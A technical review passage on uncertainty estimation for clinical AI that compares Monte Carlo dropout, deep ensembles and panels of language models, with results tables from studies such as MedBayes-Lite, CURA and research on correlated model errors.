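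The result also depends on the prior. In the example with networks A and B, changing the prior for A from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the predicted probability of embolism from 0.75 to 0.58 on the same data. In a real network there is no medical reason to prefer one prior variance over another, so developers tune the variance, along with $\beta$ or the tolerance in TFB, to get good calibration on labeled cases. Xiang and colleagues found their method robust across several prior variances on their question sets, but a hospital would have to repeat the check on its own patients.

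All of these methods need access to the weights, so a hospital that uses a closed model cannot apply them unless the provider does the averaging.

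## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout produces many versions of a network from one set of trained weights by randomly switching off units. It doesn't require the curvature measurement of the Laplace method or the learned variances of variational methods, but the network must have been trained with dropout. Many small text classifiers and image models were trained this way, but few of the generative models that run agents were.

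### The algorithm

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's units to zero during training. A unit is one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next layer. Each unit has a fixed probability of being set to zero, called the dropout rate, and every training example gets a new random pattern of zeros, called a mask. A rate of 0.1 is common in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Dropout discourages the network from relying on any single unit, which makes it less likely to memorize its training examples. Software normally turns dropout off after training, so that the same input always gives the same output.

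Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The software runs a case $x$ through the network $M$ times, with a new mask $z_m$ each time, and averages the probabilities:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x; z_m)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x; z_m)$ denotes the network's raw scores under mask $z_m$. A developer can measure uncertainty by the variance of a probability across the passes, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, or the mutual information, which is the epistemic term from Bayesian averaging.

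In the hypothetical case of the woman with chest pain, the X-ray classifier gave pneumonia a probability of 0.10. The table shows two sets of five passes that each average 0.10.

| | Stable film | Unstable film |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
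| Mutual information (nats) | less than 0.001 | 0.100 |

The entropy of the average is the same for both films, so it doesn't reflect the one pass in five that put pneumonia at 40%. An agent could detect this disagreement from the standard deviation or the mutual information and ask a radiologist to read the unstable film. The average also becomes more precise with more passes. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of five passes typically differs from the average over all possible masks by about 0.07, and the average of fifty passes by about 0.02.

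### The Bayesian interpretation

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that a network trained with dropout has already gone through a form of variational inference. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting to zero every weight that multiplies it. If $V$ is a layer's trained weight matrix, one pass therefore uses

$$W = V\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

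where $z_j = 0$ means that unit $j$ is off. Random masks thus amount to random draws of the weights, and they define a distribution $q(\theta)$.

Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximizes the variational objective. Applying one random mask per example estimates the first term, which measures fit to the data, from a single draw. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, takes the place of the second term. Training this way approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

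The argument assumes dropout before every layer of weights, both in training and in use, and a weight decay that corresponds to a sensible prior. It also assumes that on-or-off weights are an adequate family for $q$. In practice, developers often apply dropout before only some layers. Gal and Ghahramani's own image experiment applied it only before the last layer, as was usual for image networks at the time.

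That experiment used a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The researchers rotated an image of a 1 in steps and ran each rotated image through the network 100 times. The network classified some of these images as a 5, but the scores for different digits overlapped widely across the passes, which correctly indicated that the classification was uncertain. On ten regression datasets, dropout also assigned higher probabilities to the test data than two other approximate Bayesian methods of the time, though most of the networks in that comparison had only 50 units.

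### Objections to the Bayesian interpretation

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, who work in medical imaging, disputed the argument in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021). They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function. Dropout switches each weight on or off, which gives 1,024 possible versions of the model. None of them matched the true function, so the dropout distribution gave it a probability of zero. Gaussian approximations did not have this problem. The trained weights and the zeros determine where the 1,024 versions lie, regardless of what the data leave uncertain. Their spread also depends on the dropout rate, which developers usually choose to maximize accuracy.

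*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a related result, that training on many copies of the same data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. For example, suppose a network with one unit and a dropout rate of 0.1 is trained to output 1 for every case. The best fit outputs 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. On average, one pass in ten therefore gives 0, and the standard deviation is 0.3 whether the training set has ten cases or ten thousand. Under Bayes' rule, a thousand times as many cases would shrink the standard deviation to about a thirtieth.

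Real datasets grow by adding new cases, which change the trained weights. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports that the dropout signal in a chest X-ray classifier tracked how well the model generalized across training sets of different sizes. A score can be useful without a sound Bayesian justification, but then only tests on labeled cases can show that it works.

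### Why generative models rarely have dropout

Dropout suits networks fine-tuned on small labeled datasets, where memorization is a risk. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) makes this point about encoders, which read a text and return a label or score, and contrasts them with large generative models, whose enormous training sets make overfitting less of a concern. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models that go through their training text only once predict text better and score higher on tests of grammar and question answering when trained without dropout. According to *Dropout-GRPO* (2026), developers of models such as Qwen2.5 often disable dropout for this reason.

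Many Llama and Qwen models have no active dropout to leave on at inference, so researchers who want to use Monte Carlo dropout have to add it themselves. They must also choose the dropout rate and where to apply it, because training did not set either. The original argument for the method does not imply that the resulting spread approximates a posterior, because these weights were not trained with units dropped.

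Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, tested whether dropout could identify points in Qwen3-4B's solutions to mathematics problems where a plausible alternative token would lead to a wrong answer. They inserted dropout at a rate of 0.1 into the model's last four layers and ran five passes. The mutual information from dropout had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing, while a token's position in the solution had an AUROC of 0.83. Only 8 of the 279 points were harmful, so both figures are imprecise. The task also differs from detecting wrong final answers.

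Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, added small random numbers to the units in roughly the top third of the layers instead of using dropout. They drew the noise once per answer, so that one perturbed network generated the whole answer, and measured how much ten answers differed. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding noise to repeated sampling raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.827 on school mathematics and from 0.774 to 0.785 on trivia. Noise also helped in the lower layers, but the best amount there was a fifth of that in the upper layers. The researchers chose the amount using validation questions, and a hospital would need labeled cases to do the same.

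A developer who fine-tunes a generative model can instead train a low-rank adapter with dropout and leave the dropout on at inference, as Samplawski and colleagues do in their benchmark. This meets the training condition only for the adapter. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Lin, Guan and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.119 for dropout and 0.058 for their own Bayesian-LoRA, with similar accuracy.

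Using dropout at inference can lower accuracy even in small text models. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 transformers with 4 million to 355 million weights to judge whether an answer or a continuation of a text was right. At the usual rate of 0.1, dropout lowered accuracy in 10 of them. The largest drop was in a RoBERTa model already specialized in question answering, which fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, about what guessing would achieve. However, Caiado and Hahsler scored each of the 100 passes separately and averaged the scores, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities before choosing an answer, which usually recovers some of the lost accuracy. The test set also had only 200 items.

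### MedBayes-Lite on medical exam questions

The most detailed test of dropout on medical text is the MedBayes-Lite study by Hossain, Nipu and colleagues. It used BioBERT and PubMedBERT, two small encoders pretrained on biomedical text. Both had been fine-tuned on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The encoders only choose among the options and are not agents. (The same study sampled answers from a generative model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but without dropout.)

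MedBayes-Lite adds three steps to a trained encoder. It averages 15 passes at a dropout rate of 0.2, applies temperature scaling to the average, and defers the question if confidence is too low. With $K$ answer options, the confidence is

$$C(p) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln K}$$

which is 0 when the probability is spread evenly and 1 when one option has all of it.

The researchers tested the encoders on 3,683 MedMCQA questions and on 973 questions from MedQA, which follows the US medical licensing exam. The MedQA questions were unfamiliar in style because the encoders had trained only on MedMCQA. The table compares the plain encoder, temperature scaling alone, dropout alone and the full layer. A "harmful" error is a wrong answer to a high-severity question with a confidence of at least 0.8. "Answered" is the share of questions with a confidence above 0.7, and the next column gives the accuracy on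 those questions.

| Test | Method | ECE | Harmful errors | Answered | Accuracy if answered | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, PubMedBERT | Plain | 0.255 | 0.056 | 0.541 | 0.571 | 0.376 |
| | Temperature | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.217 | 0.721 | 0.375 |
| | Dropout | 0.087 | 0.009 | 0.200 | 0.723 | 0.392 |
| | Full layer | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.818 | 0.392 |
| MedMCQA, BioBERT | Plain | 0.317 | 0.067 | 0.508 | 0.457 | 0.517 |
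| | Temperature | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.618 | 0.515 |
| | Dropout | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.189 | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| | Full layer | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.714 | 0.521 |
| MedQA, PubMedBERT | Plain | 0.325 | 0.213 | 0.541 | 0.437 | 0.539 |
| | Temperature | 0.094 | 0.015 | 0.106 | 0.583 | 0.533 |
| | Dropout | 0.171 | 0.045 | 0.201 | 0.483 | 0.558 |
| | Full layer | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.539 | 0.554 |
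| MedQA, BioBERT | Plain | 0.410 | 0.217 | 0.486 | 0.288 | 0.724 |
| | Temperature | 0.162 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.182 | 0.726 |
| | Dropout | 0.253 | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.292 | 0.724 |
| | Full layer | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.143 | 0.720 |

For PubMedBERT on MedMCQA, temperature scaling and dropout each removed about two-thirds of the expected calibration error (ECE), and together they reduced it to 0.023. In the other three tests, dropout alone was clearly worse calibrated than temperature scaling alone. Combining them gave the lowest ECE in all four tests.

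The ranking of the answers did not improve. On MedMCQA, AURC was 0.376 for plain PubMedBERT and slightly worse with the full layer, at 0.392. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 57% to 82%, but only because the system answered 10% of the questions instead of 54%. The plain encoder's risk-coverage curve is almost the same, so it would be about as accurate if it answered only the 10% of questions on which it was most confident.

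Dropout also did not help where models showed little overconfidence. On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, four fine-tuned encoders had an ECE between 0.060 and 0.075 without the dropout layer and between 0.071 and 0.078 with it. AURC was slightly worse with the layer for all four.

The researchers also varied the dropout rate for PubMedBERT on MedMCQA, with 15 passes and no temperature scaling.

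| Dropout rate | Accuracy | ECE | Answered at 0.7 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.5% | 0.156 | 34.2% | 0.377 |
| 0.2 | 46.6% | 0.083 | 19.7% | 0.390 |
| 0.3 | 43.9% | 0.031 | 8.2% | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.010 | 0% | 0.593 |

The encoder with a dropout rate of 0.5 was the worst system but had the best ECE. Its accuracy was not much better than guessing among four options, and its confidence matched that accuracy almost perfectly. Raising the dropout rate lowers confidence much as raising the temperature does, but it also damages the predictions. This supports the objection of Le Folgoc and colleagues that the developer's choice of rate largely determines the spread.

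### Unfamiliar questions and corrupted inputs

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues regard their result on the unfamiliar MedQA questions as their strongest. On these questions, the harmful error rate was about 21% for both plain encoders, and the full layer reduced it to 0.2% for PubMedBERT and zero for BioBERT.

But with the layer, the models also answered almost no questions. At the 0.7 threshold, PubMedBERT answered 2.6% of the 973 MedQA questions, or about 25, and BioBERT answered 0.2%, or about two. A system that defers every case makes no harmful errors, so a low count of harmful errors means little unless the system also answers a useful number of questions. The answers were also unreliable, with PubMedBERT right on 54% of its answers and BioBERT on 14%. With 25 answers, chance typically moves accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so PubMedBERT's 54% is not clearly better than the plain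 encoder's 44%. The layer did not improve PubMedBERT's AURC either, which was 0.539 without it and 0.554 with it.

Temperature scaling alone had already cut harmful errors to 1.5% for PubMedBERT and 0.4% for BioBERT, with the models answering more questions. BioBERT was a poor candidate for any such method because its accuracy on MedQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The 21% depends on the study's keyword rules, which label a question high-severity if it contains terms such as "diagnosis", "treat" or "acute". For the plain PubMedBERT, the rate of harmful errors nearly quadrupled, from 5.6% on MedMCQA to 21.3% on MedQA. The share of all questions that it answered wrongly with a confidence above 0.7 rose much less, from 23% to 30%. Much of the increase in the harmful-error rate therefore probably comes from MedQA questions containing more of the keywords.

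Another test measured how far the layer's confidence fell when 300 MedMCQA questions were altered. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered it by 0.051 on average and adding a contradictory symptom by 0.033, while removing a key piece of evidence lowered it by only 0.015. Corrupting a number, such as a vital sign, raised it by 0.001, even though the encoder's answer changed in 14% of those cases. If someone had recorded the woman's pulse as 18 instead of 118, a system like this would probably give no warning. Dropout varies the network but not the input, so every pass uses the same wrong number.

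### What dropout adds to temperature scaling, and its cost

In the MedBayes-Lite tests, adding dropout to temperature scaling lowered ECE by a further 0.05 to 0.08 but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Results on general text classifiers are similar. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that dropout improved the calibration of a BERT encoder, but temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on questions like those used in training.

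Unlike temperature scaling, dropout can also measure disagreement between passes. MedBayes-Lite makes little use of this disagreement because its confidence depends only on the averaged probabilities. It would therefore assign the same confidence to the stable and unstable X-rays in the example above. Its results do not establish whether mutual information would identify errors better on medical questions.

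The extra time is small for an encoder. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds for one ordinary pass of Bio_ClinicalBERT, a similar model with 108 million weights. Five dropout passes took 33 milliseconds, ten took 60, twenty took 119 and fifty took 299, while memory use stayed at 0.43 GB. Five passes took barely longer than one, which fits Gal and Ghahramani's observation that passes can run in parallel. For a classifier that reads one X-ray or one note, even fifty passes take less than a third of a second. A generative model needs much more computation, and Lin, Guan and colleagues report that four dropout passes require about four times as much as an ordinary adapter. An agent would need that extra computation at every step where it used the method.

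## Deep ensembles and panels of different models

Deep ensembles get different versions of a network by training it several times, whereas Monte Carlo dropout gets all its versions from one set of trained weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Training a large language model five times is too expensive for nearly everyone, so researchers have tried cheaper substitutes, from several small classifiers on one model to panels of models from different companies.

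### How a deep ensemble works

The developer trains $M$ networks, often five or ten, on the same labeled cases. Each starts from different random weights and usually sees the cases in a different order. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data about equally well, so the runs end with different weights. The networks mostly agree on cases like those in the training data, because the data determine the answer there, but they may disagree on unusual cases.

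A deep ensemble averages its networks' predictions, as in Bayesian averaging, and disagreement among the networks measures epistemic uncertainty. But each network is the end point of a separate training run and has equal weight, so the ensemble takes only one point from each of several solutions.

Let $p_m$ be the probability that network $m$ gives to a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, and $\bar p$ the average over the networks. The gain from averaging follows from an exact identity:

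$$(\bar p - Y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m - Y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the mean squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose three networks give the woman with chest pain probabilities of embolism of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the CT scan shows a clot. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117. The average prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.027 is the variance. An ensemble's Brier score is therefore never worse than the mean of its members' scores, but averaging gains nothing if the members always agree. The ensemble can also do worse than its best member, which here had a squared error of 0.01.

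### Why the members must make different mistakes

Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a panel takes the majority answer. The table compares three situations. In the middle column, all three models get the same 10% of questions wrong, and each independently gets one in nine of the remaining questions wrong.

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
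|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 23.7% | 0% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy when unanimous | 98.5% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Majority errors with a dissenting vote | 92% | 23% | none |

When panel members share half of their errors, the majority vote loses less than three percentage points of accuracy, but agreement is no longer a useful sign that an answer is right. With independent errors, a unanimous answer is almost certainly right, and at least one member dissents in nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes. With half of the errors shared, unanimous answers are right slightly less often than split ones (86.2% against 88.9%), so a doctor who trusted unanimity would be worse off than one who ignored it. Adding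 members would not help much, because the shared 10% error rate remains however large the panel is.

### Cheaper ensembles for language models

The substitutes differ in what they vary and in what their members share. The last column of the table concerns gaps in the base model, meaning things it never learned or learned wrongly.

| Members | What varies | What they share | Can disagreement reveal a gap in the base model? |
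|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | All the weights | Training data and design | Yes, where the data leave the answer open |
| Output heads on one frozen model | A small final classifier | The model's representation of the patient | No, if the representation lacks the information |
| Adapters on one frozen model | A small set of added weights | The base weights | Rarely |
| Prompts or roles for one model | The instructions | All the weights | Only if the gap makes the answer unstable |
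| Models from several vendors | Weights, methods and some of the training data | Much of the public text | Yes, if only some of the models have it |

An output head is a small classifier that turns a model's internal representation of a text into a probability. If the frozen model represents notes the same way whether or not they mention a rare clotting disorder, every head receives the same input and none can tell the patients apart. The heads can still disagree if there were too few labeled cases to determine where the boundary between outcomes lies. Adapters can change the representation somewhat, but as with Bayesian averaging, they help only if the fine-tuning data teach the model the distinction it misses.

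Rewording the prompt takes the fewest resources and tests whether the answer depends on the wording. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* tested six open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on published case reports, using eight paraphrased prompts. Averaged over the models, this prompt ensemble detected wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.694, lower than the 0.760 achieved by using the probability a model assigned to its chosen option under a single prompt.

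### Several classifiers on one frozen model

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Tasks with (Large) Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used EHRSHOT, a collection of records from 6,739 patients at Stanford Medicine. Their frozen model, pretrained on 2.57 million patient records, reads sequences of medical codes rather than text and was not part of an agent. For each of ten yes-or-no predictions, they trained small two-layer classifiers on the model's representation of the patient and combined five, with different random seeds and settings, into an ensemble. For comparison, they applied Monte Carlo dropout to a single classifier at a rate of 0.5.

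| Prediction | ECE, single | ECE, dropout | ECE, ensemble | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay over seven days | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.166 | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Low platelets | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.018 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| High potassium | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.025 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Low blood sugar | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.136 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
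| Low sodium | 0.316 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 1.69 | 0.91 |
| Anemia | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.199 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| New high blood pressure | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.091 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| New high blood lipids | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| New heart attack | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The ensemble had the lowest ECE on all ten tasks, but its two largest gains, for platelets and potassium, are misleading. The single classifier's negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those tasks was 0.69, the same as always predicting 50%, so its training had evidently failed. Another single classifier, which predicted all five laboratory results together, had an ECE of 0.020 for platelets and 0.025 for potassium.

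On the other eight tasks, the ensemble reduced ECE by 4% to 50%. But its NLL was still above 0.69 on four of them, which is worse than predicting 50% for every case. Averaging helped most where the single classifiers were very overconfident, but the averaged probabilities were still poor. Chen and colleagues did not test whether temperature scaling would have done as well.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, found much smaller gains from an ensemble. They used the free-text discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a database from a single US hospital, to predict five outcomes: death in hospital, death within 7 days of discharge, death within 30 days of discharge, discharge within 12 hours of admission, and more than a day in intensive care. They fine-tuned three small language models, froze each one, and trained classifiers on its representations of the summaries.

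The table gives their results with BioGPT for death within 30 days, which occurred in 2.87% of about 323,000 hospital stays. AUROC measures how well the predicted risks rank patients. The last row, calculated from the death rate, is for a forecast that gives everyone a 2.87% risk.

| Method | Brier score | NLL | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.064 | 0.231 | 0.024 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.020 | 0.869 |
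| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.063 | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.880 |
| CURA | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 0.890 |
| Constant 2.87% | 0.028 | 0.130 | not calculated | 0.5 |

The gain was small partly because the baseline already averaged 32 heads that were trained together. The "deep ensemble" averaged five such sets, all on the same frozen model. Early stopping also limited how overconfident each set could become.

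CURA (Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment) changes what the heads learn instead of adding more of them. To the usual loss it adds a term for each patient:

$$-\lambda\big[(1-a)\ln u + a\ln(1-u)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome, $u$ is the entropy of its prediction divided by the largest possible entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. This per-patient term is large when a confident prediction is wrong or an uncertain one is right. For a patient who survives, lowering the predicted risk of death from 10% to 2% reduces the bracketed penalty from 0.65 to 0.19. Another term uses the 200 training patients whose notes have the most similar representations. If ten of them died, it pulls the prediction toward 5%, and it pulls hardest where the neighbors' outcomes are most mixed. The Brier score was 0.045 with the per-patient term alone and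 0.053 with the neighbor term alone.

The improvement is real but starts from a poor baseline. The constant forecast has a better Brier score and NLL than CURA on this task, and the same is true for the other four outcomes. CURA ranks patients well for death after discharge, which a constant cannot do. A model that ranks patients this well should also beat the constant on Brier score. CURA probably doesn't because Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare positive cases in the loss function when training every method. If a death counts ten times as much as a survival, a patient with a true risk of 3% gets a prediction of about 24%. Every member of an ensemble trained this way overestimates risk, so averaging their predictions does not remove the error. Dividing the predicted odds by the weight might have corrected much of it, but the study did not test that.

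The gain was smaller with the other two language models. CURA lowered the Brier score for 30-day mortality from 0.101 to 0.088 with BioClinicalBERT and from 0.111 to 0.098 with ClinicalBERT. The study calculated every method's uncertainty from the averaged probability, so it did not test whether disagreement among ensemble members would identify errors.

### Why dropout sometimes looks better

*Hesitation is defeat?* (Manzo and Ive, 2025) is a study of whether a model is uncertain about the same cases as people. Manzo and Ive trained BERT, a small text classifier, to decide whether a chest X-ray report describes edema (fluid in the lungs), using a dataset with 65,833 reports labeled for it. They compared ten dropout passes with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Both methods were right about 89% of the time.

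They had no labels from several doctors, so they used two rule-based programs, CheXpert and NegBio, which mark each report as positive, negative or uncertain. A report counted as doubtful if the programs disagreed or either marked it uncertain. The table shows the correlation between this doubt and two measures of the model's uncertainty.

| Sign of doubt | Spread, dropout | Spread, ensemble | Entropy, dropout | Entropy, ensemble |
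|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programs disagree | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| CheXpert marks "uncertain" | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NegBio marks "uncertain" | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The spread of predictions tracked doubt more than twice as well with dropout as with the ensemble, while the entropy of the averaged prediction tracked it equally well with both. This is probably because the researchers assigned each "uncertain" report a positive or negative training label at random, which makes the best possible prediction for such a report close to 50%. That uncertainty is aleatoric, so the members of a good ensemble should all agree on 50%. Dropout produces spread there because the same small disturbance of a network's raw score moves a probability near 50% about five times as far as one near 95%.

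When the researchers labeled all the uncertain reports positive instead, the correlation between spread and disagreement was 0.15 for dropout and 0.16 for the ensemble. Which method does better also depends on what is being measured. Ensembles had lower calibration error than dropout on all ten tasks in Chen and colleagues' study, and they ranked errors better in the MedBayes-Lite study. A hospital choosing between the two would need to decide whether it wants to find ambiguous reports, wrong answers or unfamiliar patients.

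### Specialist roles on one model

Some developers build panels by giving one language model several roles. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, Martinez (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer exam questions as a lung specialist, a cardiologist, a neurologist and a gastroenterologist. In each role, the model gave an answer, an explanation and a stated confidence.

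A consistency check then adjusted the confidence. The model drew four factual questions from the specialist's explanation and answered them twice, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. A program compared each pair of answers by the words they had in common. With $C$ for the stated confidence and $I$ for the share of pairs that did not match, the specialist's score was

$$S = C\,(1 - I)$$

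A specialist with a stated confidence of 0.9 and one mismatch in four would score 0.675. The panel chose the answer with the highest total score. If the vote was split, the panel's confidence was $v\bar S + (1-v)S_{\min}$, where $v$ is the share of specialists who chose that answer, and $\bar S$ and $S_{\min}$ are the mean and lowest of their scores. Suppose three specialists choose pulmonary embolism with scores of 0.9, 0.675 and 0.45, and the fourth chooses a heart attack with 0.9. Pulmonary embolism wins with a total of 2.025 against 0.9, and the panel's confidence is 0.75 × 0.675 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.62.

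The main test used 250 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, most chosen because the specialists disagreed. The single specialist in the table is the lung specialist.

| System | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single specialist | 54.4% | 0.90 | 0.355 | 0.574 | 116 |
| Single specialist with check | 54.4% | 0.42 | 0.178 | 0.556 | 207 |
| Panel without check | 57.2% | 0.91 | 0.336 | 0.587 | 464 |
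| Panel with check | 59.2% | 0.57 | 0.091 | 0.630 | 833 |

The panel alone barely changed calibration. The check produced most of the improvement, mainly by lowering confidence that had been near 90% regardless of the question. It lowered the single specialist's confidence too much, to an average of 42% on answers that were right 54% of the time. Neither step made the system good at identifying errors. With 250 questions, an AUROC near 0.6 typically varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the rise from 0.574 to 0.630 is also uncertain.

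The specialists and the check all run on the same weights. If the model has learned something false, it can give the same false answer with and without the explanation, and the score stays high. On 250 questions from Indian entrance exams, which mostly test isolated facts, adding the check to the panel lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 44.0%. The full system needed about 16 times as many model calls as one specialist. Martinez acknowledges that the study did not compare it with asking one model the same question repeatedly with equal compute, so the benefit of the specialist roles remains unproven.

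### Panels of different models

Chen and colleagues tested a panel of two models with different weights, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on the same ten prediction tasks. They translated the medical codes into text, drew 100 records for each of three groups of tasks, and collected five yes-or-no answers to each question from each model. The entropy of a single model's five answers did not detect its errors. The AUROC averaged 0.49 for each model over the ten tasks. The entropy of the ten pooled answers had an average AUROC of 0.65 and beat both single models on nine tasks.

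This is the most encouraging result for panels in the clinical studies, but some of the gain may come from the larger number of answers, since the pool had ten and each single model only five. The pooled answers also predicted the outcome itself poorly, with an AUC below 0.33 on four of the five laboratory tests, when guessing would give 0.5. Both models date from 2023 or earlier.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models from six providers, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 3,076 medical questions in September 2026. A vote of all twelve answered 88.0% correctly, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. Even the best four-model panel, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, reached only 89.4%. The full panel cost ten times as much as the best model.

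Agreement between models may still help in deciding which answers to trust. All twelve models were right on 47.1% of the questions and all twelve were wrong on 3.5%. A unanimous answer was therefore right at least 93% of the time, compared with 88% for the vote overall. The study did not measure uncertainty, so it is unclear whether using the best model's own confidence to select half of the questions would have been as reliable, at a tenth of the price.

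### How often models make the same mistake

If twelve models with these accuracies erred independently, they would practically never all miss the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option general-knowledge questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On another question set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which cause models that give the same correct answer to be marked wrong together.

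Errors overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. This makes panels less useful, because a hospital would naturally choose the most accurate models available. Products from different companies may also be the same model. A product from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

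Results from other fields are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If $M$ forecasts have errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

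$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15% of the variance, and adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the reduction above 23%. Averaging three independent forecasts would remove 67%. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because unforeseeable events cause errors in every forecast, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

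Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the closest clinical measurement in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 open-weight models 200 radiology questions in text form and formed four panels of three. On average, all three members of a panel chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions. If each member had erred independently on 15% of the questions, all three would have been wrong on 0.3%, and they would not always have chosen the same option. The panels were also slightly less accurate, on average, than their best members.

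The researchers repeated the test with passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, giving every model the same passages for a question. In the panel with the largest models (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1), this reduced wrong answers from 29 to 26, but unanimous wrong answers rose from 14 to 18. The counts are small, but they fit the idea that shared evidence can make errors more alike. With the passages, a rule that deferred split votes to a radiologist would have caught at most eight of the panel's 26 errors.

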